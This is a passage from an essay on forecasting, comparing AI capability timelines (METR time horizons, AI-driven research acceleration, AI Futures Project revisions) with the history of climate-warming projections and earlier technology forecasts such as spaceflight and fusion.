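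Errors in the current horizon affect a forecast date less than their size suggests. A METR (2026) note on the method's limits gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. That range spans a factor of 11, which is about a year of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests the effect of errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress. The doubling time changed by no more than 10% in any of the tests, though a bias that depends on task length could still affect it.

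Still, noise of this size can mislead a forecaster in the short run. In January 2026 Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best year-end horizon, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the previous record. In March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. But by November public models had reached 27 hours, close to her original median. She may have been too quick to call her forecast a failure, though the comparison is rough because METR had moved to harder tasks.

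### Why task length may be the wrong threshold

A 2,000-hour horizon would not mean that AI could replace an employee for a year. As METR's note explains, the horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace in a single task, with a 50% success rate. An employee who failed at half of their projects would soon be dismissed. The human completion times are also least reliable for the hardest tasks. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

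Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks got hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. By METR's revised figures, models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. This could have made the old trend too fast to extend. But horizons have since grown faster on the harder stretch, so the underlying improvement probably sped up by more than the doubling times suggest. Nobody has enough very long tasks to know whether another easy or hard stretch lies ahead.

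The tasks also favour work that a computer can check. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI research includes plenty of work that a computer can't check.

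In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) tries to measure the difference between tests and ordinary work by comparing horizons projected from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's AI use. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons for real work also double every 3.6 months, it delays the date by only 18 months. Naam's more serious objection is that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than projected. If it doubles every seven months, real work is almost three years behind the tests, and the delay is longer for higher thresholds. Four months is too short to settle which rate is right, and companies may also be giving their models harder and messier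 work as the models improve.

### When AI speeds up AI research

The crossing-date formula assumes a constant growth rate. But AI now does part of the research that improves AI, so each advance could make the next one come sooner. The table shows how long it would take to cover a remaining distance equal to six or twelve years of progress at the old pace.

| Pace of progress | Six years' worth | Twelve years' worth |
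|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6 years | 12 years |
| Twice the old pace | 3 years | 6 years |
| Twice the old pace, then doubling every two years | 2.1 years | 3.2 years |
| Twice the old pace, then doubling every year | 1.6 years | 2.4 years |

With strong feedback, the distance matters much less. Doubling it adds six years at the old pace but only about nine months in the last row. The date then depends mostly on whether the acceleration continues, which a forecaster can't tell from the trend so far. The pace could level off if improvements become harder to find or researchers run short of computing power for experiments.

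The best evidence on the current pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models, at least on well-specified tasks, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 or 3 times.

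METR based its public estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Progress that would take six years at the earlier pace would take about five and a half years at the lowest of these rates and about two at the highest.

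When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Outsiders cannot check which explanation is right because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers.

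METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it has multiplied the pace by about 1.7 (2^0.8). Making each researcher 1.7 times as productive would have a much smaller effect, because research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster researchers do not supply. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. The acceleration so far has come from people and AI working together, so it is weak evidence about how fast AI would improve without human help.

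Few forecasters had expected a speed-up this large. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had predicted AI would speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz found it hard to understand why people were generally surprised, since six weeks earlier Anthropic itself had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times.

### How the AI Futures Project moved its dates

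The AI Futures Project publishes its assumptions along with its dates, so outsiders can see which assumptions caused each revision. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027* in April 2025, their median dates for AGI were somewhat later than 2027, and progress then fell behind their scenario. By the end of that year, Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" was late 2029. The group defines this as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

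In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved that date to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

A simple extrapolation shows how much each change matters. The best model at the time had an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours. Assuming a 2,000-hour working year, reaching the threshold takes 66 months with the old numbers and 42 with the new ones. Changing only the doubling time brings the date forward by 18 months, and changing only the required horizon brings it forward by 9. Kokotajlo's own dates are earlier because in his model the doubling time keeps getting shorter. Lowering the required horizon was a judgement, since no measurement shows what an Automated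 Coder needs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough.

In that August update they therefore added a method based on coding uplift, or how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. In the model, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, and it has to rise from 1 to 19. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that takes 21 months and gives a date of May 2028.

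Here the starting point is as uncertain as the threshold. An Anthropic staff survey put the current uplift at 4, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low. The forecast date is September 2027 with a starting uplift of 4 and spring 2030 with 1.04. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 would delay the forecast date by less than four months.

The August forecasts combined uplift, time horizons and company revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. Less than three months later, METR's report led them to change their forecasts again. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They found that even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive of the three versions, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by then.

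The forecasters also began to focus on a harder milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. AI reaches it when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | earlier by a similar amount |
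| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland's November revision was even larger than the change in dates, because the milestone also became more demanding. In August he expected AI to take over programming in 2030, and three months later he expected it to take over all AI research by the end of 2027. The revision would have been less surprising to anyone who had read his August range instead of the median. That range was very wide, with a 10% chance of an Automated Coder before mid-2027 and a 10% chance of one after October 2070.

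When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the cause may be bad luck, but more likely the model left something out. METR's figure is also uncertain. If the true speed-up at Anthropic was 1.3 instead of 2, AI contributed a factor of only about 1.2, and the August model's error was much smaller. Lifland and colleagues could not say with confidence what had gone wrong.

They supported the new date with several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extending self-reported productivity gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their old model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. Most of these methods rely on Anthropic's data or METR's reading of it, so an error there would affect them together, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. The February date also comes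 from the small share of runs that happened to fit, and if the model is missing something important, those runs may have matched for the wrong reasons.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with moving the dates earlier but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He warned that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can change the date dramatically, and advised people to prepare for 2027 without relying on that date.

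Lifland and colleagues also made their November forecast conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. In the same post, they call for companies to pause or slow down, and for an international agreement to follow. If they persuade people, human-level AI will arrive later than they forecast, even if they were right about how much progress was needed and how fast it would otherwise come.

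## Climate change as a forecast that was right in outline

Forecasts of global warming also depend on how much coal, oil and gas people decide to burn, which nobody knows in advance. Climate scientists still predicted decades ahead that the planet would warm, and came fairly close on the amount. They managed this partly because they understood the physical cause, because CO2 builds up slowly, and because they were forecasting averages, which do not depend on any particular day's weather.

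### Why scientists could predict warming but not weather

Sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, which gives off heat as infrared radiation. CO2 absorbs some of this radiation, as the physicist John Tyndall showed in his laboratory in 1859. *Climate Impact of Increasing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide* (Hansen, Johnson and colleagues, 1981) compares the surface temperature to the depth of water in a leaky bucket. Water flows in at a constant rate and runs out through holes. If the holes shrink slightly, the water rises until the higher pressure pushes it out as fast as it comes in. Similarly, extra CO2 makes it harder for heat to escape, so the surface warms until the planet again loses as much heat as it gains.

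The amount of CO2 in the air changes slowly compared with the amount already there. In 2000 the concentration was about 370 ppm and rising by about 2 ppm a year. A forecast that overestimated that growth by a quarter would have been off by 5 ppm after ten years, a little over 1% of the total.

Weather is much harder to predict because small errors grow quickly. In *Climatic Predictability*, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975) estimated that errors in a forecast double about every three days. An error of one degree would become eight degrees after nine days if nothing slowed its growth. Measuring today's weather twice as accurately would extend the forecast by only three days. Lorenz concluded that nobody would ever forecast day-to-day weather more than a few weeks ahead.

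Lorenz then distinguished two kinds of climate prediction. The first kind describes how the climate will develop from its present state, for example whether next winter will be colder than normal. It has the same weakness as a weather forecast, though slow-changing influences such as sea temperature can extend its range. The second kind describes how the climate would differ if some outside condition changed, and Lorenz's example was a doubling of CO2. Predicting this does not require knowing the order in which warm and cold days will come. In the same way, someone in January can predict that July in London will be warmer, because the sun will be higher, without being able to forecast the weather on 10 July.

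Lorenz pointed out that calculating the effect of doubled CO2 does not predict the future unless someone also predicts that CO2 will double. He thought people would want to know how the next century would differ from the present one, but might have to settle for knowing what a doubling would do.

### The warming formula

A short formula gives the conditional answer for the planet's average temperature:

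ΔT = S × log₂(C/C₀)

Here C₀ is the starting CO2 concentration, C is the new one and ΔT is the eventual warming. S is the *climate sensitivity*, the warming that each doubling of CO2 eventually causes. The concentration rose from about 280 ppm before industrialisation to about 420 ppm in the early 2020s, a factor of 1.5. The base-2 logarithm of 1.5 is 0.585, so if S is 3°C, the eventual warming is about 1.75°C.

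The actual warming so far is lower, at around 1.2°C since 1880 according to *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations* (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025). The main reason is that the oceans warm slowly and absorb heat that would otherwise warm the surface. Particles from burning fuel also reflect some sunlight, while methane and other greenhouse gases add warming. Because the formula covers only CO2, it can't be checked directly against measured temperatures.

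Because warming depends on the logarithm of CO2 concentration, errors in projected CO2 have little effect on the forecast. The 1972 projection for 2000 was about 10 ppm too high, which changes the eventual warming by only 0.12°C. Errors in S matter much more. For the rise from 280 to 420 ppm, warming is 1.2°C if S is 2°C and 2.3°C if S is 4°C.

### From Arrhenius to Manabe

The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius was trying to explain the ice ages when he wrote *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* (1896). He calculated by hand how different amounts of CO2 would change the temperature in each season and at every tenth degree of latitude. He noticed that each time CO2 was multiplied by the same factor, the temperature rose by nearly the same amount. The modern formula uses this same logarithmic relationship. He estimated that doubling CO2 would warm the Earth by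 5–6°C.

Arrhenius was much further off on the date than on the amount of warming, which he put at about twice today's usual figure. According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), he thought CO2 would take perhaps 3,000 years to double if people kept burning fuel at the 1896 rate. By 1908, coal use had grown so much that he expected warming within a few centuries. CO2 could now double by the late 21st century, in about one-fifteenth of the time he first estimated.

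Most experts rejected Arrhenius's theory for the next half-century. In 1900 the physicist Knut Ångström published measurements suggesting that CO2 already blocked nearly all the radiation it could, so adding more would make no difference. Others pointed out that water vapour absorbed much of the same radiation. Both objections failed because heat escapes into space from the thin upper air, where extra CO2 still has an effect. Arrhenius explained this in a long reply, but other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood it. In 1931 E. O. Hulburt of the US Naval Research Laboratory calculated that doubling CO2 would cause about 4°C of warming, but he published in a physics journal that few meteorologists read.

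In 1938 the English engineer Guy Callendar argued that CO2 had risen by about 10% in a century and had already warmed the planet. He was right that CO2 causes warming, but later research found that most of the warming up to 1940 was natural. The American Institute of Physics says the scientists who dismissed him were "reasoning well enough" from what they knew. So a reader in 1940 would have had little reason to choose Callendar's forecast over his critics'.

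The predicted warming also depended enormously on the assumptions, as Fritz Möller found in 1963, and he called the whole theory "very questionable" (Mitchell, *How a 1967 study greatly influenced climate change science*). In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald largely solved this problem by including the heat that rising air carries upwards and assuming that warmer air would hold more water vapour. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Carbon dioxide heats the atmosphere* (2021) gives their results as 2.36°C of warming for doubled CO2 and 2.28°C of cooling for halved CO2. These are nearly equal, as the logarithmic formula implies.

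| Estimate | Warming from doubled CO2 | Eventual warming from 280 to 420 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhenius, 1896 | 5–6°C | 2.9–3.5°C |
| Hulburt, 1931 | about 4°C | 2.3°C |
| Callendar, 1938 | 2°C | 1.2°C |
| Manabe and Wetherald, 1967 | 2.36°C | 1.4°C |
| Usual central estimate today | 3°C | 1.75°C |

Manabe and Wetherald also found that extra CO2 would warm the lower atmosphere but cool the upper atmosphere. A brighter sun would have warmed both, so scientists could test the cause of the warming as well as its amount. Satellites and weather balloons have since recorded warming in the lower atmosphere and cooling in the upper atmosphere.

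### Hansen's forecasts of 1981 and 1988

James Hansen, a climate scientist at NASA, was willing to give dates. In *Climate Impact of Increasing Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide*, he and his colleagues predicted that warming from CO2 would stand out from natural variation by the end of the twentieth century, and that the 1980s would probably be warmer. Both predictions were right. They allowed almost twenty years for the first, much longer than a typical swing between warm and cool years.

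In 1988 Hansen's group published three projections that depended on future emissions. In Scenario A emissions grew fast, in Scenario C people cut them drastically, and Scenario B was "perhaps the most plausible". RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, which climate scientists updated in January 2026, gives the warming rates since 1984:

| | Warming per decade |
|---|---|
| Scenario A | 0.35°C |
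| Scenario B | 0.29°C |
| Scenario C | 0.15°C |
| Observed | 0.23°C |

Hansen's preferred scenario, Scenario B, warmed about a quarter too fast. It got the direction right and gave a useful estimate of the amount of warming, but anyone who used it to predict when a particular temperature would be reached would have chosen too early a year.

### How 17 projections turned out

Hansen's projections are famous, so they may not be typical. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues searched the literature for early papers that gave both future temperatures and future CO2. Adding the main projections from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave them 17 projections, published between 1970 and 2001. They compared each with the warming that followed, up to 2017 at the latest. They counted a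 projection as consistent with observations if the difference between projected and observed warming could plausibly be zero, given the uncertainty in both.

Ten of the 17 passed. Four of the others had too much warming and three had too little.

A climate model can fail this test even if its physics is right, because its makers also had to guess future emissions. Hausfather and colleagues did not rerun the old models with the actual emissions. Instead they compared how much warming each projection had for a given amount of *forcing*, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other human influences add to the climate, in watts per square metre. They expressed the result as the warming that would accompany a doubling of CO2:

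implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

Doubling CO2 adds about 3.7 watts per square metre of forcing. If the temperature rises by 0.5°C while forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, the implied warming per doubling is 1.85°C. This figure is lower than S because it measures warming while the oceans are still warming up. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

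Scenario B was one of those that passed only the second test. It overestimated warming between 1988 and 2017 by 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% too fast, mainly because Hansen's group had overestimated methane and industrial gases called halocarbons. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves an error of about 21% in the warming per unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty.

The improvement from ten to 14 overstates the benefit of allowing for emissions, because the average skill score that Hausfather and colleagues calculated was 0.69 on both tests. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting no change. Allowing for emissions raised some scores and lowered others, because several projections from the 1970s contained two errors that partly cancelled out. Ignoring the delay caused by the oceans exaggerated the predicted warming, while leaving out every greenhouse gas except CO2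 reduced it. One projection from 1970 scored 0.91 for temperature but only 0.41 once forcing was taken into account.

Still, the early projections did better than simply extending the recent temperature trend, which would have been a sensible alternative. In the early 1970s scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades, so extending the trend would have given little or no warming. The modellers predicted a change that was not yet visible in the temperature record, which extrapolation could not have done. One member of the team that evaluated the projections worked at the NASA institute where Hansen had built his models, but the team published its data and code for others to check.

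### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Newer climate models have not always matched observed warming better than older ones. The Climate Brink's *Comparing climate models with observations* (2025) compares three generations of models with the warming since 1970.

| Models run around | Average warming since 1970, compared with observations | Average passes 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | about right | about 2030 |
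| 2011 | about 10% too fast | about 2030 |
| 2020 | about 23% too fast | about 2025 |

Some of the 2020 models had climate sensitivities above 5°C, well above the range the IPCC considers likely. Hausfather, who wrote the comparison, removed the models that warmed too strongly. The rest matched the observed trend much better and passed 1.5°C around 2030.

Between 2011 and 2025, however, the planet warmed at about 0.4°C a decade, twice the rate for much of the period since 1970 and faster than the older models had projected. Hausfather suspects that part of this warming is natural, because the period began with La Niña, which cools the planet for a year or two, and ended soon after El Niño had warmed it. He puts the human contribution nearer to 0.27°C a decade. An apparent slowdown in warming between 1998 and 2012 led to a similar argument, but the slowdown largely disappeared as scientists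 corrected the measurements and later years were warmer.

In 1996 the IPCC also projected that sea level would most likely rise by almost 8 cm in thirty years, and it rose by 9 cm, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* (2025). But the IPCC underestimated the water from melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, so it must have overestimated the other causes by about 1 cm. These errors partly cancelled, which made the forecast look better than the IPCC's understanding of the causes justified.

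### What remained hard to predict

The year the planet passes a given temperature is much less certain than the warming itself. If the planet warms by 0.2°C a decade, a natural swing of 0.1°C moves the crossing date by five years, and at 0.27°C a decade it moves the date by almost four. In 2024 the temperature was 1.47°C above the average for 1850–1900, but that was partly because of El Niño, so that year's temperature doesn't show that the long-term average was about to pass 1.5°C.

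Forecasters who agree about the warming trend can still disagree about a single year. In June 2026, Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues predicted in *Yes, 2026 is on Track to be the Hottest Year* (2026) that the year would set a temperature record. At the end of July, the forecast in Skeptical Science's *Why Hansen may end up being right about 2026* (2026) gave 2026 a 66% chance of coming second to 2024, which left about a one-in-three chance of a record.

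Forecasts for particular regions are also less reliable than forecasts for the planet. Simpson and colleagues reviewed how well models reproduce past trends when given the actual greenhouse gas levels and other influences on climate. The models did well on global temperature, Arctic warming and the worldwide increase in heavy rainfall. They correctly showed the contrast between wet and dry parts of the tropics growing, but by the wrong amount. They failed to reproduce some regional changes at all, including the strengthening of the winter jet stream over the North Atlantic, which affects rainfall in Europe. In most simulations, the temperature difference between the eastern and western tropical Pacific shrank, but it actually grew.

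A model can also match observations for the wrong reason. RealClimate's *Model-Obs Comparisons* reports that predictions of Arctic sea ice went from "much too stable to about right" over several generations of models. But Simpson and colleagues cite a study which found that, in the 2011 generation, only the simulations that overestimated global warming lost as much ice as the real Arctic.

Abrupt changes are even harder to forecast, because the warming formula assumes that the climate responds smoothly. Lorenz used the term "almost intransitive" for systems that stay in one state for a long time and then switch to another without any obvious outside cause. He thought the Earth's climate might be one, with ice ages and warm periods as its two states. Scientists now consider it possible, though unlikely, that part of the Antarctic ice sheet will collapse before 2100. If it does, a forecast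 that is right about the average temperature in 2100 could still badly underestimate the rise in sea level.

### Which uncertainty matters at which distance

*The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) calculates how much of the uncertainty in temperature forecasts comes from natural variation, differences between models and future emissions. It uses 15 climate models, each run with three emissions scenarios from 2000 to 2100.

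| Distance | Largest source of uncertainty in most regions |
|---|---|
| First decade | Natural variation (typically 40–60% of the total) |
| Fourth decade | Differences between models |
| Ninth decade | Future emissions, except near the poles, where models still differ more |

Natural swings in temperature stay about the same size while the expected warming grows, so they matter less in longer forecasts. After forty years they are about a tenth of the expected global warming. Differences in emissions matter little at first because the climate responds slowly. The three emissions scenarios gave nearly identical temperatures until around 2025 but very different ones by 2100.

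Because of these opposing effects, the forecast of global temperature is most informative roughly forty years ahead, when the uncertainty is smallest compared with the expected warming. For the British Isles, where natural swings are larger, that point comes after about 65 years. A ten-year forecast can therefore be less useful than a forty-year one, at least for someone who wants to know how much the climate will change.

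Hawkins and Sutton warned that their 15 models did not cover every possibility and left out some processes, such as the effect of warming on how much CO2 plants and soils absorb. They expected better estimates to change the numbers but not the general pattern for the next few decades.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI has some of the features that made warming predictable. Developers can measure the computing power they use for training, which has grown for decades, much as scientists measure CO2. Knowledge also accumulates, because published methods stay available. Progress on particular tasks is harder to predict than the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, just as warming in particular regions is harder to predict than warming of the whole planet.

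But no agreed equation links the inputs of AI to what it can do. Scaling laws predict only a model's error on text. The estimates of climate sensitivity from 1896 to 1967 in the table above differed by a factor of three, while Cotra's estimates of the computing needed for transformative AI spanned 17 orders of magnitude. Climate scientists could also measure the result they were predicting in degrees, but no score on the index marks human-level AI.

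Feedback is another important difference. The climate has feedbacks, since warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. In Manabe and Wetherald's calculation this nearly doubled the warming. If each degree of warming causes a further f degrees, the total for every initial degree is

1 + f + f² + … = 1/(1 − f)

Feedback doubles the warming when f is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when f is 0.9. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit. The Earth's temperature has stayed within bounds because a warmer planet also radiates more heat into space.

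For AI, f would be the amount of further improvement each advance produces by helping researchers make the next one. Nobody knows whether it is above or below 1, or how long it would stay there. METR's finding of a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic does not settle either question. Uncertainty about f therefore affects the shape of an AI forecast as well as its size.

AI also has less inertia than the climate. Different emissions scenarios took about 25 years to produce noticeably different temperatures, but a company can stop a training run in a day and investors can withdraw their money within a year. Human choices, including AI policy, could therefore become the main source of uncertainty much sooner in AI forecasts than in climate forecasts.

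Today's AI forecasts are more like Arrhenius's climate forecast in 1896 than Hansen's in 1988. Arrhenius had a plausible mechanism and a rough number, but no theory that other experts accepted. His estimate of the warming was about twice today's estimate, but nobody at the time could have known whether he was off by a factor of two or ten.

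## When the arrival of a technology can be foreseen without its date

Climate scientists could forecast warming because physics gave them a formula for it. No formula tells anyone which machines people will build, but some forecasters have still described a technology correctly decades before it existed. Such forecasts seem safer when five conditions hold:

- Physics allows the technology, preferably because nature already does something similar.
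- Demand for it is strong and will last.
- Many groups can work on it, by several routes.
- Developers can measure their progress.
- Cost, law and public refusal are unlikely to stop it.

People knew from watching birds, long before the Wright brothers, that something heavier than air can fly, so doubters could argue only about engines, weight and control. Human brains likewise show that matter can be intelligent, using only about 20 watts. Neither example shows how hard it is to build a machine that does the same.

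Lasting demand keeps people searching after they fail. If researchers have a 5% chance of success each year, they have a 40% chance of succeeding within ten years and a 92% chance within fifty. A forecaster can therefore expect the discovery without knowing its date, if someone will pay for fifty years of work.

If several routes could lead to a technology, a forecast of its arrival doesn't depend on one idea working. Suppose ten groups each have a 30% chance of success. If their chances are independent, at least one group succeeds 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If they all depend on the same unproven step, the chance that any group succeeds stays at 30%. When progress can be measured, developers can see which route is working, funders have a reason to keep paying, and outsiders can notice when progress has stopped.

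People can also choose not to use a technology they know how to make. Biologists cloned a sheep in 1996, and many countries have since banned the cloning of people. Muehlhauser's list of events that could upset AI forecasts includes societal collapse and a reluctance to continue developing AI, for example because of widespread safety concerns.

Muehlhauser also thinks it is probably easier to forecast what a technology will do than how it will work, because people have stronger incentives to get the result than to use any particular design. Buyers of computers want more calculations for their money and mostly don't care which kind of chip performs them, so the price of computing in twenty years is easier to predict than the design of the machines.

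### What simultaneous inventions show

A forecast could easily fail if the technology depended on one exceptional person, who might die young or work on something else. In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had apparently made independently. The list includes calculus, oxygen, natural selection and the telephone. A passage by the writer Brian Potter in (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts that Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office only a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray.

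More recent inventions fit the pattern too. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce invented the integrated circuit within months of each other around 1959. Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a history that lists 23 inventors of incandescent light bulbs before Edison.

Some of the 148 cases are weak. Ogburn and Thomas admitted that people disputed many of the claims and that one person's contribution was sometimes much more complete than another's. They credited both Kant and Laplace with the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, though Kant published 41 years earlier and in less detail. They also credited the Wrights and Samuel Langley with the flying machine for work done by 1901, but the Wrights first flew under power in 1903, and Langley's piloted machine crashed that year.

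The list also has no denominator. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that it proves only that simultaneous discovery is possible, because nobody counted the discoveries that one person made alone. He gathered studies that did try to count:

- In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%.
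- Among proteins whose structure biologists worked out between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% had more than one independent discoverer.
- The US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications, or 0.02%.

Counting rival discoveries understates how replaceable inventors are, because others usually stop looking once they hear that someone has succeeded. Clancy therefore asks what would have happened if the discoverer had given up, assuming that the yearly chance of someone else succeeding stays the same. The last column extends his calculation to a century.

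| Yearly chance that someone else finds it | Still missing after 20 years | Still missing after 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 10% | 12% | under 0.01% |

Important ideas probably belong near the bottom of the table, because more people work on them. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that the broad development of knowledge is robust but its details are not, which favours outline forecasts over detailed ones. He makes an exception for ideas whose importance nobody sees in advance. Few people look for those, so they can stay undiscovered for a long time.

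Simultaneous inventors also tend to have read the same books. When they arrive at the same invention, it shows that the invention was likely given what people knew then, but not that every society would have reached it. Ogburn himself noted that people seemed to have invented the wheel in only one place. During the Cold War, when American and Soviet mathematicians had little contact, the American Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem of a type that Soviet mathematicians had studied in depth.

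Even when more than one person could make an invention, its date is not fixed. According to another of Potter's essays in (Roughly) Daily, historians say the science behind the maser, the forerunner of the laser, existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined the parts. Nikolai Basov and Aleksandr Prokhorov developed the same idea in the Soviet Union at about the same time, so the maser did not depend on Townes.

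### Spaceflight and satellites

In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published a calculation showing that rockets could leave the Earth. The speed a rocket gains is

Δv = u × ln(m₀/m₁)

where u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km a second, including losses to gravity and air. Burning hydrogen with oxygen, as Tsiolkovsky proposed, gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km a second, so the fuelled rocket has to weigh about 8.5 times as much as the empty one. At half that exhaust speed, it would have to weigh 72 times as much. The formula showed that spaceflight was possible and which fuels would make it practical.

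Tsiolkovsky had much less reason to expect demand. Hardly anyone in 1903 wanted to pay for a trip into space, and the money eventually came from governments that wanted missiles. The rocket that launched the first satellite in 1957 was designed to carry a hydrogen bomb. Someone who applied the five conditions strictly in 1903 would have rejected a forecast that came true. Tsiolkovsky set *Outside the Earth*, a novel rather than a forecast, in 2017, 56 years after the first person reached space.

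Arthur C. Clarke had a stronger case in 1945, when he proposed relaying radio signals from satellites that orbit the Earth once a day and so stay above the same spot. Three would cover nearly the whole planet. Germany had just shown that large rockets worked, the orbit followed from Newton's laws, and telephone companies and broadcasters already paid for long-distance links.

Clarke suggested that this might be half a century away, but the first satellite in such an orbit flew in 1964 and a commercial one followed in 1965. He also expected the relays to be crewed space stations, but electronics became small and reliable enough to work without crews. He predicted the capability correctly but not the design, as Muehlhauser's argument would suggest.

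### Five technologies that failed or came late

Fusion, which powers the Sun by joining light atoms, is certainly possible. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control it within two decades. Physicists can measure their progress by multiplying the density of the hot gas by its temperature and by how long it holds its heat. That product rose at least a thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s. In 2022 an American laboratory fired 2.05 megajoules of laser energy at a pellet and got 3.15 megajoules out, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

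No power station runs on fusion yet. The leading designs needed enormous machines, so only a few groups could try them, and each attempt took decades. A fusion plant also has to compete with other sources of electricity. Bhabha could have foreseen that competition in 1955, when coal was cheap and fission was on the way, but nobody then knew how badly hot gas would leak heat. Fusion may still arrive, in which case Bhabha would be wrong only about the date.

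Supersonic airliners arrived, but in far smaller numbers than forecast. US officials in the 1960s expected airlines to buy about 500 supersonic aircraft by 1990, but only 14 Concordes entered service, carrying passengers from 1976 to 2003. High fuel costs and noise kept the market small. In 1964 the US government flew supersonic jets over Oklahoma City for six months, and about a quarter of the residents interviewed said they could not learn to live with the booms. Planners therefore had a warning nine years before the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973.

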